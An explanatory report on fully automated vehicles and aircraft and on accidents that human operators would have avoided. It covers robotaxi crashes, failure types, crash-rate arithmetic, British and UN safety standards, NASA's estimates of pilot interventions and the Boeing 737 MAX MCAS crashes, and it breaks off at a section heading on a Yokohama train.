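# Fully automated control systems and accidents that human operators would have avoided

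## Full automation and the ways vehicles can fail together

Full automation is control of a machine without an operator. Nobody on board has the job of driving or flying it, and nobody at a remote console is ready to take over in time to prevent an accident. Driverless taxis and many metro trains already run this way. Part of their appeal is safety, since a computer does not get drunk, tired or distracted. Can such a system be safer on average and still cause accidents that an operator would have prevented?

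Arithmetically, an automated system can crash less often than human drivers and still have crashes that they would have avoided. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its research, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), put the crash rate of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, 68% below that of human drivers in four American cities. At that rate, the robotaxis have 32 crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. Some of those 32 may be crashes that no human driver would have had, and the average would be the same. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports both the company's claim of a low crash rate and that a California regulator had just called its cars an "imminent hazard" and taken them off the freeways.

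### The control loop, and what an operator adds to it

Engineers describe automatic control, from a thermostat to an autopilot, as a loop. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of finding hazards in complex systems, Leveson and Thomas (2018) draw this loop as a controller that sends commands to a physical process and gets back information about their effect. Thomas (2024) shows what happens inside the controller. The feedback goes into a process model, the controller's stored picture of the current situation, and the next command depends on that picture.

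*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes each part of a simple control system for train doors. Sensors report how far the door has opened and whether anything blocks it, while other inputs give the train's motion, its position and any emergency. The controller uses this information to update its model, which records the train's motion as stopped, moving or "unknown", whether the train is at the platform, and whether a person is in the doorway. If the model shows that the train is stopped and aligned with the platform, the controller can command the door to open. An actuator then moves the door, the sensors report its new position, and the controller updates the model. If a passenger steps into a closing door, the controller updates the model again and stops the door.

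A control loop can fail even when every part of it works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal in the landing sensors. This noise was normal for the hardware, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

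Suppose a rucksack strap, too thin for the sensor to detect, is caught between a train's closed doors while its owner is still on the platform. The control system's model lists the doors as "fully closed" with "no person in doorway", so the train is allowed to leave. A guard beside the door can see the owner walking, then trotting, alongside the carriage, and can hold the train even though every reading permits it to go. The guard can see more than the few quantities the door's designers chose to measure, but may also be looking the other way. An operator acts as a second control loop around the first, and is useful mostly because the two have different senses and different faults.

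*Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) describes a similar incident on the road, in which a driverless Waymo crossed crime-scene tape into a blocked intersection on the night of 20 November 2026. Support staff then guided it out from a distance. Most drivers would have known what the tape meant. This kind of help is called remote assistance, in which staff advise a vehicle or confirm its choices without continuously driving it. In Phoenix, it did not prevent the car from entering the intersection. A vehicle with remote assistance therefore still counts as fully automated, as long as nobody has the task of catching its mistakes in time.

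### Assistance, supervised automation and full automation

Most machines that people call automated have an operator. The usual terms for road vehicle automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines levels 0 to 5. *Levels of Automation*, by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the same levels in plain language. For studying accidents, the levels fall into three groups.

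| Degree of automation | What the system does | What the person must do | Road-vehicle levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Warns, intervenes for a moment, or helps with either speed or steering | Drive and watch the road | 0 and 1 |
| Supervised automation | Handles speed and steering together, or all of the driving for a time | Watch throughout (level 2) or take over on request (level 3) | 2 and 3 |
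| Full automation | Does all the driving, within a limited area (level 4) or on every road (level 5) | Ride | 4 and 5 |

NHTSA classifies level 2 as driver assistance because the driver remains fully responsible. The table instead groups it with level 3 because safety at both levels depends on a person who may have had nothing to do for the past half hour.

Two details of the SAE standard affect how a crash is classified. A level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in the next village. The level also depends on the role the design gives a person, regardless of what that person is doing. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, still has the role of driver. So if a car at level 2 hits something while its driver is asleep, the crash counts as an accident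 of supervised automation, even though nobody was driving.

Aviation has long experience with failures of supervised automation. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an online flight safety reference page, explains that automation turns pilots into monitors, a job that people do badly for long periods. A pilot who always flies with the autothrottle (the device that sets engine power) engaged can lose the habit of checking speed, and may then miss even a large deviation after the device disengages. In Amsterdam in 2009, the crew of a Boeing 737 did not notice that the engines were at idle during the approach, and then mishandled a last-minute recovery. In San Francisco in 2013, the crew of a Boeing 777 mismanaged the automation on approach, so that the autothrottle set the engines to idle, and decided too late to abandon the landing.

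In accidents like these, the pilots had the duty and the means to save the aircraft but lacked a correct picture of what the automation was doing. Better displays or more practice at flying by hand might have given them one. A fully automated vehicle has no operator who could become confused or intervene, so when it reaches the limit of what it can handle, the outcome depends on what its designers programmed it to do there. Usually that is a safe stop, the state a system enters when it cannot continue safely, which road-vehicle standards call a "minimal risk condition". The Amsterdam crash is therefore poor evidence about what aircraft without pilots would do. Removing the crew would have removed their confusion, but it would also remove the crews who notice and correct problems on other flights.

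### Where full automation operates

Robotaxis are the most visible example in late 2026. In September, FOX 4's *Driverless robotaxis to expand into more US cities* (2026) reported that Waymo planned to add Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities, and that Amazon's Zoox had begun charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. By mid-November, Waymo had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

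On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing their repeated entry into active construction zones. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On freeways, Waymo therefore went back from full to supervised automation, while its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets with nobody in the driver's seat.

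Driverless metros are older and attract less attention. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since the 1980s, and Copenhagen's metro since it opened in 2002. Control room staff watch the line and deal with disruptions, but they do not drive the trains. Delivery drones are harder to classify. Companies such as Zipline and Wing send small aircraft along planned routes with no one steering, while a remote supervisor oversees several flights at once. Whether an operation counts as fully automated depends on whether the supervisor could step in soon enough to prevent a collision, which varies between operations.

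Passenger airliners are not fully automated. An autopilot can fly most of a journey and, at suitably equipped airports, land the aircraft in fog, but airliners still carry two pilots whose job is to take over. One likely reason is that an airliner at cruising height has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, whatever has broken, while a train can stop on its track and a car can usually stop somewhere, though not always somewhere safe.

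### Three ways for several vehicles to fail

A fleet of robotaxis runs on common software, so one flaw can affect thousands of cars, whereas a human driver's bad habits stay with that driver. The June 2026 recall reported by FOX 4 covered about 4,000 Waymo vehicles because of the risk that they would drive into construction zones. When several components or vehicles fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The failures can happen one after another or all at once. Group accidents can also happen without any fault.

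In a repeated failure, several vehicles make the same mistake one after another because they share a fault. For example, a haulage firm might buy trailers with mirrored rear doors, and robotaxi software might mistake the reflection for open road. One car hits a parked trailer on Monday morning, a second hits another across town at lunchtime, and a third crashes the same way on Tuesday. The cars have no contact with one another, and each would have crashed even if it had been the only robotaxi in the city.

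This differs from a run of human errors in how the crashes are distributed. Suppose 100 cars pass such a trailer in one morning. If each has its own driver, and each driver independently has a 1% chance of misjudging the trailer, the expected number of crashes is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If all 100 cars instead run the same software, with a 1% chance that it cannot recognise the trailer, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no crashes and a 1% chance of 100. In practice the company would presumably ground its fleet well before the hundredth crash. Repeated failure leaves some time between the first accident and the next, so how much harm follows depends on how quickly somebody notices the pattern.

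In a simultaneous failure, many vehicles fail with no interval between them because something they all depend on fails or changes. Suppose every robotaxi in a city must stay connected to one server, and the server's security certificate expires at midnight. Six hundred cars lose the connection in the same second, and each makes a safe stop wherever it is, including one across the exit of a fire station. None of the cars has misjudged the road, and any one of these stops would be a nuisance, but together they block the city.

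Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this on the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferry moved, the parked rental cars moved with it, and the devices disabled them all. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. These were ordinary cars with ordinary drivers, but the drivers could do nothing, so a human operator is no protection if the design provides no way to override the machine.

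The remaining kind of failure is interaction failure, an accident caused by how automated vehicles respond to one another, though each may work as designed. For example, two delivery drones might meet head-on at the same height. Each follows a rule to climb when an object comes within 50 metres, which is sensible for avoiding a kite. Both climb at the same rate and collide ten metres higher. Testing either drone against a fixed obstacle would not have revealed the problem. Leveson and Thomas make the general point that components can cause an accident together even when none has failed and all meet their requirements.

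The three kinds of failure can overlap. If the same company made both drones, they had the same climbing rule, and someone could call that a common cause. The cases differ in what a vehicle would have done alone. The robotaxi would still have hit the mirrored trailer, but a single drone would have flown safely past the kite.

### The Phoenix crash of 16 November 2026

A crash that damaged two robotaxis is a useful test of these definitions. At about 11:15 on a Monday morning, four vehicles, including two Waymos, collided near 20th Street and Van Buren Street in Phoenix, Arizona. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported one person with life-threatening injuries and two with lesser ones. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reconstructs the sequence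 from local news reports. Surveillance video shows both Waymos stopped at the intersection when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. Waymo said the impact pushed that car into the second Waymo in the next lane, and that the car also hit the vehicle behind it. The person in critical condition was the SUV's driver.

The crash involved two robotaxis, but the sequence of events gives no sign of a shared fault. A repeated failure would require both cars to have made the same mistake, and both were stopped, the first at a traffic light, according to Waymo. Nor was it a simultaneous failure, because nothing that both cars depended on failed at that moment. Neither car responded to the other. The second Waymo was hit because it was in the adjacent lane, and a car with a human driver would have been hit there too.

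An operator in the first Waymo also could probably have done little, with an SUV heading toward it and other vehicles alongside and behind. The operator best placed to prevent the crash was the SUV's driver. These conclusions are tentative because Phoenix police are still investigating. They have said only that speed may have contributed, and they had no estimate of the SUV's speed. A finding that the first Waymo had stopped where a human driver would not have stopped would be a reason to reconsider whether a human operator could have avoided the crash.

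## Failures a human operator would have avoided: definition and evidence

The claim that an operator in the first Waymo could have done little is a counterfactual about what would have happened if a person had been driving and everything else had stayed the same. A human-avoidable failure is also defined by a counterfactual, as an accident of an automated system that a stated kind of human operator would probably have prevented in the same situation. The definition includes "probably" because nobody can rerun a crash with a different driver.

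Whether a human would have avoided a crash can depend on when the comparison starts. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs out from behind an ice-cream van ten metres ahead. At that speed a car covers almost 14 metres in a second, which is about the time a driver needs to react, so a person who took over at that instant would have hit the child too. A person who had driven the whole street might have noticed the van, expected children, slowed to 25 km/h and avoided the crash. Starting the comparison at the top of the street is fairer, since an operator would have been driving all along, but it is much harder to simulate.

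### Accidents added and accidents removed

For a whole fleet, the comparison is a sum over the types of situation the vehicles encounter. For each type, *w* is the number of times vehicles encounter it (the exposure), *h* is the probability that a human operator has an accident in it, and *a* is the same probability for the automated system. Σ means the sum over all types.

Accidents added = Σ *w* · *a* · (1 − *h*)

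Accidents removed = Σ *w* · *h* · (1 − *a*)

The first line counts the cases in which the automated system crashes and the human would not have. The second counts the reverse. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net change, and the cases in which both would have crashed cancel out:

Net change = Σ *w* · (*a* − *h*)

In an invented example with only two types of situation, the ordinary ones might be pedestrians at marked crossings, and the odd ones might be people in everyday clothes waving traffic around a fallen tree.

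| | Ordinary encounters | Odd encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (*w*) | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| Human accident probability (*h*) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | |
| Automated accident probability (*a*) | 0.00001 | 0.2 | |
| Accidents with human drivers | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Accidents with automation | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Accidents added | 10.0 | 19.8 | 29.8 |
| Accidents removed | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.8 |

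Automation cuts the total from 101 accidents to 30, but a human driver would probably have avoided almost all of those 30. Readers would think the system was a disaster if a newspaper reported only the 30 crashes, and they would miss its particular weakness if a company published only the total.

The improvement also depends on how rare the odd encounters are. Automation prevents 90 accidents in the ordinary encounters but adds an average of 0.19 accidents per odd encounter, so the benefit disappears at about 474 odd encounters instead of 100, which is still fewer than one encounter in 2,000. A fleet could reach that number by moving to a city with more roadworks, with no change to its software, and a company with little experience of the new city would have a poor estimate of *w* for the situations that matter most.

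### When both would have crashed

The formulas for accidents added and removed assume that the two outcomes are independent within a type of situation. Multiplying *a* by (1 − *h*) is correct only if knowing that the automated system crashed gives no information about whether a person would have. Often it does give information. For example, if black ice causes a crash in an otherwise ordinary encounter, a human driver would have faced the same ice.

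To drop the assumption, let *c* be the probability that both would have crashed. Accidents added are then Σ *w* · (*a* − *c*), and accidents removed are Σ *w* · (*h* − *c*). The net change is the same as before because *c* cancels, but the number of crashes that count as human-avoidable changes.

If the overlap in the example is as large as it can be, a person would also have crashed in all ten of the ordinary encounters where the automated system crashes. In the odd encounters, the one human crash coincides with one of the 20 automated ones. Automation then adds 19 accidents and removes 90. With no overlap, it adds 30 and removes 101. Accidents fall by 71 either way, but the human-avoidable share of the automated system's accidents can be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

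Assuming that human and machine crashes are independent gives 29.8, almost the top of that range. The same happens whenever accidents are rare, because the product of two small probabilities is tiny. Assuming independence is then nearly the same as assuming that human and machine never crash in the same case, so estimates made this way tend to overstate how many of a system's accidents a person would have avoided.

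A high count does not prove that the automated system has a defect, either. If one human driver replaces another who is equally good, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident in every encounter, each would have about 100 accidents over a million encounters. If their accidents are independent, the first driver would have avoided practically all of the second driver's, because only chance determines which encounters end in accidents. Situations in which *a* is larger than *h* point to a real weakness. In the earlier example, these are the odd encounters, where automation has 20 accidents and people would have had one. People would have avoided at least 19 of those 20, however much the two sets of accidents overlap.

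Crash statistics, such as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure for Waymo, can show the net change, because calculating it requires only the two accident rates. Counting the failures a human operator would have avoided requires examining each crash individually.

### Which human?

So far *h* has described an unspecified human, but people differ enormously in how they drive. The next table keeps the example's automated system and its 30 accidents but varies the person the system replaces. The probabilities are again invented.

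| Human driver | *h*, ordinary | *h*, odd | Accidents with this driver | Change under automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 305 | −275 |
| Average | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 101 | −71 |
| Competent and careful | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 20.5 | +9.5 |
| Expert | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 10.1 | +19.9 |

A machine that is much safer than a tired driver can still be less safe than a careful one, so the right comparison depends on the question. If robotaxis mostly replace people driving home at two in the morning, the tired driver is the right comparison for predicting the number of injuries. The average driver is the right one if automation replaces everybody. The competent and careful driver is already the legal standard for licensed drivers, and the expert shows what is possible with human senses and reflexes. In an airliner, the natural comparison is with two trained professionals, so the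 case for automation is harder to make there than on the road.

The choice of human driver matters less when judging individual crashes. Even the tired driver gets through 95 of the 100 odd encounters, and would have avoided about 29 of the automated system's 30 accidents if the driver's failures are independent of the system's. So people who disagree about whether a fleet is safe enough may still agree that almost anybody would have avoided a particular crash.

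### The careful and competent driver in British law

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The official legislation website lists the section as not yet in force.

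The second aim is the net change in the formula, with *h* taken from all actual drivers, including drunk ones. The first aim uses a careful driver's *h* instead. The system in the example meets the second aim but not the first, because its 30 accidents are fewer than the average driver's 101 but more than the careful driver's 20.5. Neither aim rules out failures that a human would have avoided. A system with 15 accidents would meet both aims, even if a person would have avoided all 15.

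The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes to hold automated vehicles to the standard of careful and competent drivers and no higher. The department considers this stricter than an average-driver standard, because the average includes skilled drivers who do not always take care, as well as drivers who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Several respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the careful and competent standard too low for machines with such good sensors. The department replied that nobody had produced a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that could be saving lives.

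It was not the only option. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, had earlier put three standards to the public:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who answered wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The fault-free driver is the most demanding standard, because such a driver has only accidents that other people cause. The Commissions recommended that ministers choose the standard.

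The draft principles set no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. According to the Department for Transport, early British deployments will be too small for statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road, too late to help decide whether to allow it there. Assessors would instead look at how well the system controls the vehicle, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts with other road users, and adapts to road and weather conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is working on a similar approach for motorway systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Such a driver would be closer to the expert in the table than most British motorists are.

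The department expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This inference is reasonable for people, because someone who drives well through 40 minutes of town traffic can usually apply the same understanding of the world to a fallen tree. An automated system might drive those 40 minutes better than any examiner and still have a one in five chance of an accident in an unusual situation that the test did not include. Some of the draft principles address this risk. Self-driving vehicles should operate only within their design limits, and they should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. Both principles are hard to test, because the assessor has to think of the unusual situations first.

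Under another of the draft principles, companies should compare their safety records with those of unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding human drivers in comparable places and circumstances. A company's safety advantage will look smaller against that group than against all drivers.

### Simulating a competent driver

The British standard concerns a level of safety, but the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) also has a rule about individual collisions. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver must take back control on request, so this report counts them as supervised systems. While active, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so a manufacturer cannot excuse such a collision by citing others that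 the system avoided.

The regulation uses simulated drivers to give guidance on which crashes count as preventable in three motorway situations. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in just ahead. In a cut-out, the car in front changes lane and reveals something slow or stationary. In the third, the car in front brakes unexpectedly. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the automated system should have avoided it too.

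*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the two simulated drivers, which can brake but cannot steer to avoid a collision. The first does not react to a car in the next lane until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to get to the brake, and it brakes hard once a collision is less than two seconds away. The second predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first if there is time.

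The three researchers tested whether these models drive like competent people, using 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the human driver's braking, and let each model respond instead. When neither the driver nor a model responded, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

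The first model crashed in three of the 38 events. It responded in 34, braking later than the human driver in 27 of these, and its median delay across the 34 was half a second. All three crashes involved a car cutting in quickly, and the model's reaction time is the same whether the other car drifts across or swerves. The second model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events. In five it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

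The volunteers were not selected for careful driving, and two-thirds of those in the sample were under 35, which makes the first model's performance look worse. However, the researchers excluded events in which the driver had been distracted. They also excluded real crashes, so every driver in the sample had necessarily avoided one. The second exclusion probably matters little, because only three of the initial 685 events were crashes. But 38 cut-ins on American roads are a small basis for judging a rule that applies to other manoeuvres and other countries.

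Errors in the two models have opposite effects on which failures count as human-avoidable. If a simulated driver reacts too late, it will crash where a real person would not, and the regulator will class a human-avoidable failure as unpreventable. A simulated driver that brakes at a neighbouring car's slightest movement will avoid crashes that no person could, so manufacturers may be blamed when their systems fail to avoid them. Olleja and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on such models until somebody has checked them against both near-crashes and crashes.

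Whether a crash counts as preventable can also depend on how an engineer summarises the other car's path. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared real recordings with simplified versions of the same events, which described the other car's movement with a few numbers. The simplification changed how the simulated drivers performed, and the size of the change varied with the type of scenario, the driver model and the criterion for passing.

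### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. According to UN News (2026), the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries that are party to the underlying agreement object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News had reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month.

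The new regulation treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define such a driver and apply the definition in their safety case. They could simulate a reference driver, as under Regulation 157, compare behaviour, as in the British draft, or combine the two. No approach would have priority.

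This flexibility avoids writing a faulty driver model into law and allows for differences in what counts as careful driving in Naples and in Oslo. But two manufacturers may judge their vehicles against different hypothetical drivers. A company that chooses its own comparison has some reason to choose a slow driver, so the standard will be only as strict as the authorities that examine the company's explanation.

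### The argument from human error

Accident investigations show that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. The usual safety argument for removing the operator is that doing so eliminates the operator's errors and should therefore prevent most accidents.

Companies use this argument to explain why they want pilotless aircraft. Wisk, a Boeing-backed developer of pilotless air taxis, cites the 80% figure in a white paper quoted by the aviation news service The Air Current, and promises to "help eliminate these errors". Uber argued in 2016 that operators of small city aircraft would want to reach full autonomy as fast as possible because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. The figures for roads are even higher. The Department for Transport gives human error as a contributory factor in 88% of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020. The American regulator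 NHTSA published a figure of 94% for serious crashes until it removed the number from its website, partly under pressure from the head of the country's accident investigation board.

All these percentages are shares of the accidents that happened with people in control. In the formula, they apply only to accidents removed, and they give only an upper limit on that number. An investigator who lists human error as one factor has not shown that avoiding the error would have prevented the accident. If a crew mishandles an engine failure, an automated system in its place would still have had to deal with the failed engine.

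The January 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others shows how much the label can leave out. The pilot was flying by sight, continued into cloud, became disoriented and lost control. An automated aircraft would presumably not have become disoriented. But as The Air Current points out, the pilot was under pressure to complete the trip, in an area where helicopters had little practical provision for flying on instruments. Automated air taxis would need that provision before they could fly in cloud, and it would make human pilots safer too. Part of the benefit that the 80% argument attributes to removing the pilot would therefore come from rebuilding the system around the aircraft.

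The larger gap is that the argument leaves out the accidents that automation would add, *a*. It treats *a* as zero in every situation that pilots now handle well.

### NASA's reply

Accident records cover the flights that went wrong and leave out those on which a pilot or air traffic controller kept a problem from becoming an accident. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) set out to fill this gap in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report. They compare it with a problem the statistician Abraham Wald faced in the Second World War. The military had mapped the bullet holes in returning aircraft and planned to put armour where the holes were. Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The military's data left out the aircraft that were lost, which is the reverse of the omission in accident records.

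According to a working group on cockpit automation that the report cites, crews deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights and usually recover without difficulty. Pilots also do much of their work before anything goes wrong. In flight data, Holbrook and colleagues found one crew that avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet by resetting the selected speed early, and another that did so by slowing its descent. Nobody files a report about such adjustments, which the pilots and controllers the team interviewed regarded as part of the job.

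The report also describes a study of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4% fully followed the published path and heights for their approach. NASA's researchers do not know how many of the other flights had a good reason, such as a thunderstorm on the route. Even so, an automated aircraft that followed the published procedure exactly would fly differently from nearly nine in ten of these flights. A designer would want to know why those flights departed from the procedure before removing the people who made the changes.

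They conclude that any estimate of how safe autonomous aircraft will be is "incomplete and inherently suspect" until someone understands what people contribute to safety. The accident record provides a lot of evidence about *h* but almost none about *a* in the situations that crews now resolve.

### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

NASA researchers later put a number on this contribution. The Air Current traces the number to a paper by Holbrook (2021), *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a set of NASA slides by Barshi (2025), gives the full calculation, which uses worldwide jet traffic from 2007 to 2016.

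1. There were 244,000,000 departures and 388 accidents, which leaves 243,999,612 flights without an accident.
2. Human error played a part in up to 80% of accidents, and 80% of 388 is about 310.
3. Pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, and 20% of 243,999,612 is about 48,800,000.
4. Dividing 48,800,000 by 310 gives about 157,000.

Pilots therefore stepped in to manage a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The arithmetic is correct, and the ratio changes little if human error contributed to somewhat fewer than the assumed 80% of accidents. Barshi also gives a range of 70% to 80%, and at 70% the ratio rises to about 180,000.

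People overstate what the calculation shows. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by the NASA team in the magazine of an American pilots' union, presents it as a "thought exercise" but then states that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" that many times per accident. The union campaigns against airliners with fewer than two pilots, so it has an interest in the number. A crew that handles a malfunction has not necessarily prevented a crash. Most malfunctions are probably minor or covered by a backup system, and the aircraft would have landed safely even if the pilots had done very little.

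The important quantity is the share of those 48.8 million flights that would have crashed without a pilot. The 20% figure gives no information about that share, but the effect of different values is easy to calculate.

| Share of malfunction flights that would have crashed without pilots | Crashes prevented, 2007–2016 | Prevented per human-error accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
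| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

If the share is one in 10,000, pilots prevented far more accidents than their errors helped to cause, but if it is one in a million, they prevented fewer. The ratio of 157,000 is consistent with every row, so it is not enough to show that pilots make flying safer than automation would.

Automation could also handle some of these malfunctions. Suppose one in 10,000 of the flights would have crashed with nobody in control, and an automated system could save nine out of ten of those. It would still lose 488 aircraft over the decade, while preventing at most 310 human-error accidents. If it could save 99 out of 100, it would lose about 49, far fewer than the 310 it could prevent. Pilots face so many malfunctions partly because designers have always been able to rely on a pilot to deal with them. The Air Current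 notes that developers of pilotless aircraft are trying to build systems that need fewer interventions.

The 20% figure is too low in some respects, because it covers only aircraft malfunctions and leaves out storms, mistakes by other aircraft and the early corrections that Holbrook and colleagues found in flight data. Barshi argues that pilots intervene in some way on every flight, which gives about 629,000 accident-free flights for each accident. Barshi considers this ratio closer to the reality of flying, but it counts every uneventful flight as a rescue. By the same method, each safe trip by a fully automated fleet could be counted as proof of the computer's skill.

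The figure of 157,000 is more useful as a requirement for designers. If pilotless airliners eliminated all 310 human-error accidents and added accidents only by mishandling malfunctions, they would do no worse than the pilots did as long as they crashed on no more than about one in 157,000 flights with a malfunction. That target is demanding because the malfunctions would include combinations that no designer had foreseen.

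It would also take a long time to find out whether an aircraft had met the standard. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, when one flight in ten million has a fatal accident, the effect of a safety change can take up to six years to appear in the accident statistics. By then, so much else has changed that it is hard to tell what caused any difference. They propose recording pilots' successful interventions on ordinary flights, which happen often enough to study while pilots are still on board.

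## How one automated machine fails where a person would not

Pilots' successful interventions mostly leave no record, but investigators can often reconstruct a failed control loop second by second. Three such investigations and a set of simulated driving tests show different ways an automated machine can fail where a person probably would not. Each case also raises the question of whether the engineering or automation itself is to blame. Better engineers could automate the same task safely if a known and affordable safeguard would have prevented the accident, but the weakness lies in automation itself if careful engineers would still have missed something that any operator would notice.

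### Acting on a false reading: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Its main input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

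On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS responded as if the wing were close to stalling and lowered the nose. The captain raised it again with the trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. Five seconds after each correction, MCAS lowered the nose again because the sensor still gave the same reading. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

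A person had plenty of evidence that the reading was false. The right-hand sensor gave a normal value, and the aircraft was flying fast with its nose at an ordinary angle. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The column shook for most of the flight, and the pilots did not respond by diving, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of the same reading.

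The pilots still could not save the aircraft. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual, so they had to work out what was happening while dealing with several alarms. On the previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta.

An Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched the motor off in March 2019, after the reading from their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, which would mean air was hitting the wing from almost directly below. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

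Whether human pilots would have avoided these accidents therefore depends on the task they were given. If they had controlled the stabiliser themselves from take-off, they would almost certainly not have pushed the nose down. Of the three crews that had to recover the aircraft after MCAS pushed the nose down, one succeeded and two failed.

The case for blaming poor engineering is strong. Aircraft designers normally avoid letting a single sensor command something that can cause a crash. Comparing the two sensors, as the redesigned MCAS does, would have exposed the fault on all three flights. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would correct a false activation within seconds. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, which made the pilots' job look easier than it was.

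However, comparing two sensors shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. When they disagree, the new MCAS switches itself off and the pilots fly without it, which works well in an aircraft with pilots. An aircraft without pilots would need software to work out which reading to trust, perhaps from a third sensor or from the aircraft's speed and pitch. Its designers would have to decide years in advance what evidence the software could use, while a pilot can use whatever is available at the time.

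### A state nobody specified: the Yokohama train

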